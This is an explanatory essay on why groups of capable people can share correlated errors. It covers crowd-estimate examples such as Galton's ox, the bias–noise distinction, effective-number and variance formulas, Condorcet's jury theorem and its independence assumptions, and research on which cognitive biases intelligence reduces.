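# Shared epistemic biases among smart people: why intelligence and good judgement do not protect a group from correlated error

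## Bias, noise and what it means for people to share an error

A shared bias is a tendency among several people to err in the same direction. It matters wherever a group's opinion carries more authority than one person's. Juries, medical boards, scientific panels and forecasting teams combine judgements partly in the hope that individual mistakes will cancel out. Mistakes in the same direction do not cancel out, and adding more people who make them does not help, however clever those people are.

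The best-known case of mistakes that did cancel out comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess the dressed weight of a fat ox (its carcass weight after butchering). The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards, discarded 13 defective or illegible ones, and ranked the other 787. He reported in *Vox Populi* (1907) that the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton’s Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and found that Galton had miscopied both figures. The median guess was 1,208 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,197, which was also the mean guess.

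Few competitors came that close. Their guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, and only one person hit the exact weight. In the ranked list, 352 guesses were too low and 434 too high, but the low ones missed by more, so the errors on the two sides balanced. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* uses the word "bracketing" for two estimates that fall on opposite sides of the truth. If one guess is 60 pounds too high and another is 40 too low, they miss by 50 on average, but their mean misses by only 10. If both guesses were too high, by 60 and 40 pounds, their mean would miss by 50, and averaging would gain nothing over picking one at random.

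Galton thought the conditions favourable, with prizes for accuracy and judgements "unbiassed by passion and uninfluenced by oratory". But the guessers may not have been ordinary people. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, suspected that the great majority were butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle, and Galton conceded that he had no facts to settle this. Their errors may also have been connected. Galton suggested that the guesses were lopsided because competitors might have relied on only a few methods. People who use the same rule of thumb tend to make similar errors.

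Now change one thing about the show. A notice beside the pen overstates the animal's live weight, everybody reads it, and every guess goes up by 100 pounds. The mean becomes 1,297. The guesses scatter exactly as before, so nobody could detect the mistake from the cards alone. An identity that Barrera-Lemarchand and Navajas (2023), in *Extremizing Judgements Produces More Inaccurate Individuals but Wiser Crowds*, use makes the difference exact:

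squared error of the mean guess = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the guesses

The variance is the square of the standard deviation and measures how far the guesses differ from one another. At Plymouth the individuals' average squared error and the variance were both about 3,831, so the crowd's error was zero. After the misleading notice, the average squared error rises to 13,831 while the variance stays at 3,831. The crowd's squared error is then 10,000, so its error is 100 pounds.

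A milder error appeared when the American broadcaster NPR repeated the contest with photographs of a cow called Penelope. According to NPR's *17,205 People Guessed The Weight Of A Cow. Here's How They Did* (2015), the guesses averaged 1,287 pounds, while the true weight was 1,355. Chance can hardly explain the 68-pound difference, because even if independent guesses had a standard deviation of 400 pounds, their mean would typically have been off by about three. The guesses clustered at 850–950 and 1,250–1,350 pounds, both below the true weight. Perhaps the photographs made the cow look small. Self-described cow experts did slightly worse than the crowd, with an average guess that was off by 83 pounds. James Surowiecki, author of *The Wisdom of Crowds*, guessed 725 pounds and said in the broadcast, transcribed in WFAE's *Weighty Issue* (2015), that he hoped somebody had guessed 2,200 "on the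 other end".

### Error, bias, noise and correlation

An error is the difference between a judgement and the truth, and is positive if the judgement is too high. We can't tell from a single error whether the same person will make it again, so we need several judgements of the same kind to define the remaining terms. In the invented example below, three people each guess the weight of four oxen. The figures in brackets are their errors in pounds.

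| | Ox 1 | Ox 2 | Ox 3 | Ox 4 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | |
| Anna | 1,060 (+60) | 1,200 (+100) | 1,260 (+60) | 1,400 (+100) | +80 |
| Boris | 1,050 (+50) | 1,190 (+90) | 1,270 (+70) | 1,410 (+110) | +80 |
| Clara | 940 (−60) | 1,000 (−100) | 1,100 (−100) | 1,240 (−60) | −80 |
| Mean of Anna and Boris | 1,055 (+55) | 1,195 (+95) | 1,265 (+65) | 1,405 (+105) | +80 |
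| Mean of Anna and Clara | 1,000 (0) | 1,100 (0) | 1,180 (−20) | 1,320 (+20) | 0 |

**Bias** is the part of an error that keeps the same direction across judgements of the same kind. Anna's is +80 pounds. **Noise** is the part that varies unpredictably between people or occasions, such as the 20 pounds by which Anna lands above or below her usual overestimate. A **shared bias** is one that members of a group have in the same direction, so averaging their judgements does not remove it. Anna and Boris share one, so their joint guess is on average 80 pounds too high, just as each of their own guesses is. Olivier Sibony gives the example of a kitchen renovation in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. If several people estimate how long it will take, their answers will differ, but nearly all of them will be too short.

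The meaning of "bias" varies across the literature. Under the definition above, Clara is exactly as biased as Anna. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, whose book *Noise* made the vocabulary popular, use "bias" for the average error of all the judges, which is about +27 pounds for these three people, and count lasting differences between judges as a kind of noise. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calls all error that stays with a judge bias, and divides it into a part common to all judges, a part common to those on the same panel, and a part specific to one judge. Averaging a panel's scores reduces only the part specific to one judge.

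**Error correlation**, written ρ, is the degree to which one person's error predicts another's on the same questions. When Anna is 60 pounds too high, Boris is 50 or 70 too high; when she is 100 too high, he is 90 or 110. Their ρ is about 0.89. Anna's errors don't predict Clara's, so their ρ is zero. The usual coefficient measures only how errors vary around each person's own average, so a constant shared bias does not affect it. If Boris added another 500 pounds to every guess, ρ would still be about 0.89. A bias that pushes everyone's guesses up on some questions and down on others does raise ρ. A temporary influence, such as poor light on the day of the show, also raises ρ, and on that day it does as much damage as a lasting shared bias.

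### Biased, and biased alike

Three claims need separate evidence: that capable people are biased, that they are biased in the same direction, and that their agreement is therefore misleading. Psychology has plenty of evidence for the first, but that evidence does not establish the second. Anna and Clara, for example, each miss by 80 pounds on average, yet the mean of their guesses never misses by more than 20.

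Kahneman, in remarks published by the bank UBS, pointed out that "bias" sometimes means a mechanism in the mind that produces errors and sometimes an average error. Character Lab's *Judgment Endnotes* add that the same mechanisms, such as mental shortcuts and preconceived opinions, can produce errors that many people share or errors peculiar to one person or situation. Anchoring, for example, pulls people's estimates towards a number they have just considered. Someone who is first asked whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than 10 metres will tend to guess a lower height than someone who is first asked about 1,000 metres. Nearly everyone may be susceptible to anchoring, but the direction of the error depends on the number.

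Barrera-Lemarchand and Navajas made use of this. In their first experiment, 120 Americans estimated 14 quantities like the Eiffel Tower one. One third answered without an anchor, one third first considered a very low number, and one third first considered a very high one. The anchored participants were individually less accurate than the others, but the average across both anchored groups was more accurate than the unanchored group's average. The researchers found the same with 396 Argentinians who estimated percentages and 620 Americans who forecast the following week's Covid-19 cases and deaths. The combined average was more accurate because the low and high anchors pulled estimates in opposite directions. In the Argentinian experiment, when the true percentage was below 50, people who had first considered 95 per cent overestimated it as a group, and averaging their estimates did not correct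 the error.

Biased people may err in different directions, so a claim that they share a bias needs a reason for their errors to line up. In Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, the researcher Jack Soll says that bracketing is possible only if people bring different information, training and approaches to the task. Members of one profession often have much of their training in common, which makes a shared bias plausible but doesn't prove it. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition (2026)* measures how far errors line up by averaging a group's signed errors in the first round and dropping the sign, so a group whose members err in opposite directions scores near zero. Participants in groups with higher scores earned less and predicted worse in all three versions of the experiment, even after the analysis allowed for each participant's own starting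 error and confidence.

Agreement among experts misleads an outsider only if the outsider cannot correct for their shared error and the error is large enough to matter. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, imagine teams at a shooting arcade, each with five members who share one rifle. One team's shots cluster on the bull's-eye. Another team's cluster just as tightly to one side, perhaps because its gunsight is bent. Someone looking at the backs of the targets, where no bull's-eye is visible, cannot tell which team shot better. An outsider who knows only that the experts agree is in the same position. An outsider who also has the experts' past record can use methods that Steyvers and Miller describe in *Cognition and Collective Intelligence*, which estimate each forecaster's systematic error from earlier questions and correct for it before averaging. Even an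 uncorrected bias may be too small to matter. NPR's crowd was 68 pounds too low, but that would not mislead anyone who only wanted to know whether Penelope weighed more than half a ton.

Shared error also differs from polarisation, in which subgroups err in opposite directions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods* reports that Democrats and Republicans are each more likely to flag the other side's content as misleading, and that these biases largely cancel in a politically balanced crowd, whose ratings of news sources come close to those of professional fact-checkers. If one party left the crowd, the remaining people would share a bias, even though no individual's views had changed. Groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's name for a close-knit group's suppression of its own doubts, is one proposed cause of shared error. It cannot be the only one, because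 Penelope's guessers answered an online poll without meeting as a group.

### What "capable" means

Intelligence is what ability tests measure. Knowledge is a person's stock of relevant facts. Good judgement is accuracy and calibration on real questions, where a calibrated forecaster is one whose 70 per cent predictions come true about 70 per cent of the time. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, could measure these separately because they ran a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 political events over two years. The participants were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, and the outcomes of the events provided a separate measure of their accuracy.

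Intelligence and good judgement overlap. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) compared traits assessed before the forecasting began and found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. But good judgement also involves other skills. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75 per cent of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. Sensitivity to base rates (how common a thing is in general) and Bayesian reasoning (revising a probability by the right amount when evidence arrives) are among the test's components that predict accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence.

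These findings give good reason to think that capable people are more often right. But they compare individuals, so they don't show whether the best performers' errors are correlated. A forecaster can rank highly because their forecasts have little noise, and still share a bias with everyone else near the top.

### The argument from capable agreement

The usual argument for trusting a consensus of capable people is that each of them is more often right than wrong about questions in their field. On this view, when several of them agree, their agreement is strong evidence, much stronger than any one person's opinion.

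Treating agreement among several people as stronger evidence than one person's answer assumes that their errors are at least partly independent. Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question start out equally likely, and five people each get such questions right four times in five. One person's "yes" makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of yes. If the five err independently, the odds multiply, and five yeses give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024 to 1. If all five took their answer from the same book, and the book is right four times in five, the odds after five yeses are still 4 to 1. Each person is equally competent in both cases, and both votes are unanimous.

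Dietrich and List (2026) prove in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that if people are independent and equally competent, the median of their judgements becomes more likely to be correct as the group grows, and the probability approaches certainty. Independence here means that, once the truth is fixed, knowing one person's judgement doesn't help predict another's. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, because people talk to one another, rely on overlapping evidence and work in the same surroundings.

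One can still treat people's errors as independent by counting such influences as part of the situation. Given the notice beside the ox, any error a guesser makes beyond the common 100 pounds may well be independent of other people's. But it is then harder to assume that guessers are competent, since anyone who has read the notice will probably guess too high. Dietrich and List therefore require only that people tend to be competent, with favourable situations at least as likely as equally unfavourable ones. Under that weaker assumption, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off below certainty because adding people doesn't reduce the chance that the situation is misleading.

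## How correlation limits what a group can know

As a group grows, the accuracy its estimate of a quantity can reach depends on ρ, the correlation between members' errors. A few lines of algebra give the limit.

### Averaging correlated errors

Suppose k people estimate the same quantity and the group takes the mean. Each person's error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. For now nobody has a lasting bias, so each person's errors average to zero over many questions. The error of the mean is the sum of the k errors divided by k.

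The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of people. Here k people contribute σ² each, and k(k − 1) ordered pairs contribute ρσ² each. Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², so

variance of the mean's error = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

If ρ is zero, this is σ²/k, which shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If ρ is positive, only the second term shrinks. One can think of each person's error as a shared piece with variance ρσ² plus a private piece with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging tends to cancel the private pieces, but the shared piece is the same in every guess, so all of it remains in the mean.

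The **effective number** translates this into people. The mean of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. Setting that equal to the variance above and solving for n gives

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Twelve judges whose errors correlate at 0.9 count as 12/10.9, or about 1.1 independent judges. A hundred judges whose errors correlate at 0.3 count as 100/30.7, or about 3.3. For a given correlation ρ, the effective number of independent judges approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ as the number of judges grows.

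| Error correlation ρ | 2 judges | 5 judges | 12 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even a weak correlation between judges' errors greatly reduces what a large group can know. At ρ = 0.1, which would be hard to notice between two people, a hundred judges are only about as informative as nine independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out such limits for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the shared part of the error as a constant penalty, however many experts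 the group consults.

As with the misleading notice beside the ox, the guesses themselves give no warning. People who guess the weight of the same ox at the same time differ only in their private pieces. Take 100 judges with σ = 60 pounds and ρ = 0.3. Their guesses would have a standard deviation of about 50 pounds, and an analyst who assumed independence would divide that by √100 and expect the mean to miss by about 5. It would typically miss by 33. (A typical error, here and below, is the square root of the average squared error.)

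Asking the same panel again may not reveal the problem either. In Arbuzov's model, the judges' lasting biases are correlated, but their chance variation from one occasion to the next is independent. If twelve judges have biases correlated at 0.9, the chance variation in their average score is only 0.29 times that of a single judge. They would give nearly the same score if they met again, yet averaging their scores would reduce bias no more than averaging those of 1.1 independent judges. Enlarging a grant panel from three such judges to twelve raises its effective number of independent judges from 1.07 to 1.10.

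The formula so far leaves out any bias that the members share on every question. If their biases average b, then

average squared error of the mean = b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

and b² does not depend on k at all. Even an infinite group of people who shared Anna and Boris's bias would still guess 80 pounds too high on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) makes the same point from the other direction. The law of large numbers does guarantee that the average of independent estimates converges on the truth, but only if each estimate is correct in expectation, and the encyclopedia calls that condition suspicious.

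Because the shared part of the error matters so much, a less accurate person can be the more useful recruit. If two unbiased experts each have a typical error of 10 and their errors correlate at 0.9, their mean has a typical error of 9.75. A third expert just like them would reduce it to 9.66, while someone with a typical error of 15, uncorrelated with theirs, would reduce it to 8.2. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) proves a more general result: a group gains most over its members when their judgements are as negatively correlated as possible, so that one person tends to be too high when another is too low. Large groups can gain little from this because the variance of their mean cannot be negative, which limits the correlation shared by every pair in a group of k people to no lower than −1/(k − 1), or about −0.09 for twelve people.

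In real groups, ρ usually differs from pair to pair. If everyone's errors have equal variance, the formula still holds with ρ as the average over all pairs, but the plain mean may then be a poor way to combine the estimates. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* finds that when experts fall into separate clusters, the best estimate is a weighted average of the cluster means. Suppose ten experts belong to one school and two to another, and their errors correlate at 0.9 within a school and not at all between schools. Weighting all twelve experts equally gives an effective number of 1.5, while weighting the two schools equally raises it to 2.2.

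### The average against its typical member

A group that gains little from averaging may still do no worse than its members would alone. The identity that the ox example relied on settles this for squared errors, and it is easy to derive. Each person's error is the distance from their guess to the group's mean plus the distance from the mean to the truth. Square that sum and average it over the members. The cross term vanishes, because the members' distances from their own mean add up to zero. What remains is

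members' average squared error = variance of the guesses + squared error of the mean

Moving the variance to the other side gives the earlier form. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 110, 120 and 130. Their squared errors are 100, 400 and 900, which average 466.7. The guesses have a variance of 66.7 around their mean of 120. Subtracting 66.7 from 466.7 gives 400, which is the mean's squared error, since 120 is 20 too high.

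Because variance is never negative, the squared error of the mean is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates. This holds whatever the biases and correlations of the estimates, and *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that they need not be independent. But a shared bias can shrink the mean's advantage to almost nothing. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the identity for committees of neural networks and observed that the members of a strongly biased committee give nearly the same answers. The variance is then small, and the committee errs about as much as its members do. If error is measured by plain distance instead of squared distance, the mean of the three guesses above has no advantage, because all three fall on the same side of the truth.

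The identity implies that more varied guesses make a better average only when they come without an equal loss of individual accuracy. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, treats overlooking this condition as a basic mathematical error in the case for diversity. If the three people had guessed 90, 120 and 150, the variance would have been 600, nine times as large. But the members' average squared error would have risen to 1,000, and the group would still have been 20 too high.

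In practice, the average prediction is often less accurate when predictions are widely spread. In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia collects economists' predictions every quarter. For forecasts of the size of the US economy in the current quarter, the correlation between the spread of the predictions and the error of their mean was +0.31. Economists disagree more and err more in quarters that are harder to forecast.

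A group's mean forecast can be no worse than the average member's and still be worse than most members' forecasts. In one round in the same data, 85 per cent of the 39 economists came closer than the mean did, because four of them were wildly wrong. Across 8,650 sets of forecasts, the mean beat most of the economists in 66.8 per cent of cases and all of them in 1.7 per cent. Reia and Fontanari then replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who had the same spread but whose errors were independent and unbiased. The simulated mean beat most members in 99.8 per cent of cases and all of them in 16.3 per cent.

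Independent, unbiased errors would rarely have produced averages as far from the truth as the real ones. The discrepancy was statistically significant in 85 per cent of cases, and Reia and Fontanari conclude that the economists' forecasts were biased. But the test cannot distinguish a lasting bias from a one-off error that everyone made in the same quarter, such as missing the start of a recession. Either would put the mean far from the truth without widening the spread. For forecasts of the size of the economy, with about 37 participants each time, the simulated average was roughly ten times as accurate as the real one. If shared one-off errors explained the whole gap, ρ would be about 0.7, and the 37 economists would count as about 1.4 independent ones.

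Reia and Fontanari think crowds owe their reputation to selective attention to the successes. That seems too harsh, because counting how many members beat the mean ignores how badly the others miss. Someone who picks an economist at random may pick one of the four who were wildly wrong. Davis-Stober and colleagues call a crowd wise if its expected squared error is no larger than that of a randomly drawn member. They applied this standard to an experiment in which Simmons and colleagues had increased people's bias by varying the information they received about sports bets. The original study had cast doubt on the crowd's wisdom, but the reanalysis found that the crowd improved on its members in every condition, although it was not particularly accurate. Both conclusions can hold, because a group can be a better choice than a random member without being accurate enough for people who need an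 accurate answer.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result about majority votes on yes-or-no questions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, the theorem assumes that all voters have the same competence, meaning the probability of answering correctly, and that it is above one half. It also assumes that one voter's being right doesn't make another any more or less likely to be right. Under these assumptions, as in Dietrich and List's result for medians, the larger an odd-numbered group is, the more likely its majority is to be correct, and that probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

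The majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows because of the law of large numbers. If each voter is right with probability 0.68, the share of correct votes in a very large group will almost surely be close to 68 per cent, which is a majority. Smaller groups also do better than a single voter, with three reaching the right verdict about 76 per cent of the time and eleven about 90 per cent.

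Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if 100,000 independent voters are each right 51 per cent of the time, the majority will be correct with probability 0.99999999987. A national electorate would then almost never choose the wrong answer to a factual question. Dietrich and Spiekermann regard this as a reason to reject the premise that voters are independent.

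Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that a secret ballot and a ban on discussion are not enough to make voters independent. These measures address the usual worry, that voters influence one another, but voters' errors can also have common causes. The two imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is imminent, and stops them from communicating. The economists all see the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and they may interpret the figures with the same theory. Even weather that gives them all a headache would make their mistakes coincide. If the first few economists turn out to be wrong, we should suspect that the figures were misleading and expect the rest to be wrong too.

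*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes causal from probabilistic independence. Opinions are causally independent if none of them affects another. Secrecy ensures this, but not the probabilistic independence that the theorem needs, because a **common cause**, a factor that influences several people's judgements at once, produces correlation without any contact between them. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that correlation between events that do not affect one another disappears once all their common causes are held fixed.

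### Independence against competence

Reichenbach's principle explains why counting shared influences as part of the situation restores independence. Many versions of Condorcet's theorem hold only the correct answer fixed, for example by considering only trials in which the defendant is innocent. But common causes still affect the votes in those trials. *Independent Opinions?* gives the example of sunny weather that makes jurors see the good in the defendant. One juror's vote of "innocent" is then evidence that the sun is shining, and so that the next juror will also vote "innocent". To make votes independent, one has to hold fixed the weather, the evidence and everything else that affects more than one voter.

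But voters then have to be competent in every set of circumstances, including misleading ones like the notice beside the ox. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, describes a trial in which an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on the security-camera footage. Jurors in that trial will rarely be right, and one who is may be right only because he wasn't paying attention. The chapter sets out the conflict roughly as follows.

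| What one holds fixed | Are the voters independent? | Is each voter more often right than wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Plausibly |
| The correct answer | No | Plausibly |
| The correct answer and all common causes | Plausibly | Not in misleading circumstances |

The two premises are logically consistent, since both would hold if shared circumstances never misled anyone. In most real decisions, though, no single row makes both plausible.

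One also cannot take independence from the last row and competence from the first. Dietrich and Spiekermann give a counterexample in which half of all questions are easy and half are difficult. Each voter is right 99 per cent of the time on the easy questions and 49 per cent on the difficult ones, which averages to 74 per cent. As the group grows, the majority becomes certain to be right on the easy questions and certain to be wrong on the difficult ones. Its overall accuracy is about 63 per cent with 1,001 voters and about 51 per cent with 10,001. Good average competence, even with independence given the circumstances, does not make large groups better than small ones.

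### Larger groups are better but still fallible

Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore require only the tendency to competence that Dietrich and List also assume. For votes, this means that questions on which each voter is right with probability 0.6 must be at least as common as questions on which the probability is 0.4, those at 0.7 at least as common as those at 0.3, and so on for every pair of probabilities equally far from one half. The counterexample fails this test because half of its questions are at 0.49 and none are at 0.51.

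If voters are also independent given the circumstances, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones. As groups grow, their reliability levels off at the share of questions on which voters are more often right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are right exactly half the time.

Suppose each voter is right with probability 0.8 on 80 per cent of questions and 0.2 on the other 20 per cent, where the shared evidence is misleading. Overall, each is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A calculation using Condorcet's theorem would assume independent voters who are each right with probability 0.68. The table compares the theorem's prediction with how often a majority is actually right.

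| Voters | Predicted if independent at 0.68 | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| 3 | 76% | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| 11 | 90% | 99% | 1% | 79% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 80% |

Eleven voters are right about 79 per cent of the time rather than 90, and adding more voters never raises this above 80. On a misleading question, a majority vote is much less likely to be right than one person, who has a one-in-five chance of resisting the evidence, and adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

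In reply to critics who doubt that voters are competent at all, Dietrich and Spiekermann mention that people who know they are usually wrong can reverse their answers. That works for someone who is usually wrong about a recognisable kind of question, but not here, because voters would have to know which questions belong to the misleading 20 per cent, and misleading evidence looks like any other evidence. Making evidence misleading less often would help more than adding voters. If the misleading share fell from 20 to 10 per cent, the limit would rise from 80 to 90 per cent.

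Even an unlimited electorate may be only slightly more accurate than a single voter. In another distribution that Dietrich and Spiekermann use as an illustration, voters are certain to be right on 10 per cent of questions, certain to be wrong on 5 per cent, and somewhere in between on the rest. A single voter is right 57 per cent of the time. Voters are more likely to be right than wrong on 65 per cent of questions, so the majority of an unlimited electorate would be right 65 per cent of the time, eight percentage points more often.

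The misleading questions cause this limit, which correlation alone would not produce. Voting differs here from averaging, where any positive ρ prevents the error from vanishing. Suppose voters were right with probability 0.9 on half of all questions and 0.6 on the rest. Their successes would be correlated, since one person's correct answer suggests that the question is easy. But as the group grew, its majority would become almost certain to be right on both kinds of question. In the example with misleading questions, the correlation between two voters' mistakes is only about 0.26, yet the majority can never do better than 80 per cent.

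Copying works similarly. The handbook chapter describes a model in which each voter would be right with probability p alone but follows an opinion leader with some fixed probability. As the group grows, the chance that its majority is right still approaches 1 if the probability of following the leader is below 1 − 1/(2p), which is 0.375 for voters who are right 80% of the time. Below that threshold, more than half of the voters can be expected to vote correctly even when the leader is wrong. Above it, the majority of a large group is wrong whenever the leader is.

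The revised theorem has a weakness in its assumption that all voters are equally competent, because a larger group can do worse if the newcomers are less competent. If one person who is right 90 per cent of the time is joined by two who are each right 60 per cent of the time, and all three judge independently, the majority is right only 79 per cent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the main threat to the claim that larger groups do better, and considers replies such as drawing each group at random or admitting that nobody knows who is more competent.

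A second difficulty is that the theorem assumes a voter is equally competent in a group of 3 and a group of 333. In practice a larger group may discuss a question less thoroughly, and its members may put in less effort because they feel less responsible for the result. According to the encyclopedia, there may then be a best size, beyond which extra members make the group less reliable. So the theorem is a better guide to the upper limit on a group's reliability than to the exact benefit of adding one more person.

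### Jurors who all see the same evidence

In a courtroom, the common cause is easy to identify. It is the evidence presented at the trial, because the law requires jurors to judge by that alone. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, build on this rule. In their model, what the defendant did affects the votes only through the evidence, so once the evidence is fixed, the truth makes no further difference to how jurors vote.

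The model has two sources of error. The evidence may mislead even an ideal observer, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and a juror may misread evidence that is not misleading. Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as the ideal observer would, and that jurors misread it independently of one another. As the jury grows, the chance that the majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 1, so the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

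The same limit applies to what an outsider can learn from the verdict. Suppose guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the evidence points the right way 90 per cent of the time, and each juror reads it correctly 80 per cent of the time. One vote for "guilty" raises the probability of guilt from 50 to 74 per cent, and three unanimous votes raise it to 89. Further votes can never take it above 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1. Twelve unanimous votes from fully independent jurors, each right 74 per cent of the time, would give odds of more than 280,000 to 1.

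In this example, a court that convicts only when the probability of guilt exceeds 95 per cent can never convict based on the jury's votes. Dietrich and List point out that even a unanimous jury of ten million would not be enough.

Adding more people would help without limit only if each brought new, independent evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run their own test on the same patient for a virus. Even though the tests are separate, something in the patient's physiology might make all of them unreliable, so the doctors' conclusions would still share a common cause.

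In a very large jury, unanimity adds little to a clear majority. If jurors read the evidence correctly 80 per cent of the time, about 80 per cent of them will vote the way the evidence points. An 80 per cent majority for "guilty" therefore already shows that the evidence points to guilt, and the remaining doubt is whether the evidence is misleading. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it is, the probability of guilt is 90 per cent, and it would still be 90 per cent if the other jurors changed their minds and made the verdict unanimous.

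## Which biases intelligence reduces and which it does not

Very capable people show smaller biases on many standard tasks, so shared bias is less of a risk for a group of them on those tasks. Popular accounts of clever people's mistakes tend to leave this out. Burgoyne (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, notes that people who score higher on tests of rational thinking also tend to have higher fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

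Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested six biases in 404 Canadian and American adults, who also took a ten-question ability test. Each participant saw one of two versions of every problem, and the difference between the two groups' answers measured the bias. People with higher ability scores showed less anchoring, less outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and less belief bias (judging an argument by whether one believes its conclusion). Ability made no detectable difference to the halo effect (letting one attractive quality influence one's judgement of other qualities), self-serving bias (taking credit for success but blaming circumstances for failure) or the conjunction fallacy (rating a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts).

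If Mandel and colleagues coded the two versions as 0 and 1, as is usual, their estimates imply that someone who got every ability question right would show almost no outcome bias. That person's anchoring and belief bias would be only about two-fifths smaller than those of someone who got every question wrong.

### Why ability helps

The usual explanation distinguishes two kinds of thinking. In the theory that Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend, fast, automatic processes supply a first answer, which stands unless slower, effortful reasoning intervenes. Intervening is thought to require the reasoner to hold back the first answer, represent the problem differently, and carry out the logical or numerical steps (Thompson, 2018). This takes both mental capacity and a willingness to make the effort.

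Psychologists test belief bias with problems like this one: "Everything that people smoke is healthy. People smoke cigarettes. Does it follow that cigarettes are healthy?"

The intuitive answer is no, because cigarettes are harmful. To do better, a reasoner must first notice that the question is about whether the conclusion follows, not whether it is true. They must also know the relevant rule, which is that if every A is B, and x is an A, then x is B. Finally, they must set aside what they know about cigarettes while they apply the rule. With "things people smoke" as A, "healthy things" as B and cigarettes as x, the conclusion follows, although one of the premises is false.

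A person can fail at any of these points. Someone who has never thought about logical validity may not know the rule, and someone who knows it may still give the first answer that comes to mind. But the test makes it easy to see that the rule applies, because participants are instructed to assume that the premises are true even if they seem false. Since everyone gets this warning, success depends largely on being able to act on it, which more intelligent people do more often.

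The advantage can disappear when people are given no warning. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many well-known biases were uncorrelated with ability, including anchoring, framing effects, outcome bias and the sunk-cost effect (persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it). The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Keith Stanovich and what IQ is good for* (2009), mentions another experiment in which people with higher ability were better at avoiding some biases.

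How much intelligence appears to reduce a bias can depend on the design of the study. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, several classic biases are largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a problem. Someone who reads both that a treatment saves 200 of 600 patients and that it lets 400 of them die may notice that the descriptions are equivalent and answer consistently, but someone who reads only one has nothing to compare it with. Real decisions usually come in one version, so tests that show people both may overstate how much intelligence helps outside the laboratory.

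### Myside bias

Myside bias, the tendency to evaluate or produce evidence in favour of one's existing opinion, is especially weakly related to intelligence. In *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task*, Toplak and Stanovich (2003) asked 112 undergraduates to write arguments for and against a position on three issues, such as whether students should pay the full cost of their university education. On all three issues, students wrote more arguments for their own view than against it, and the more able students' arguments were just as one-sided as everyone else's.

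The imbalance was smaller among students in later years of university, even after the analysis allowed for age and ability. University may teach people to think of objections. But the study compared different students at one point in time, so the difference could also arise because the most one-sided students were more likely to drop out.

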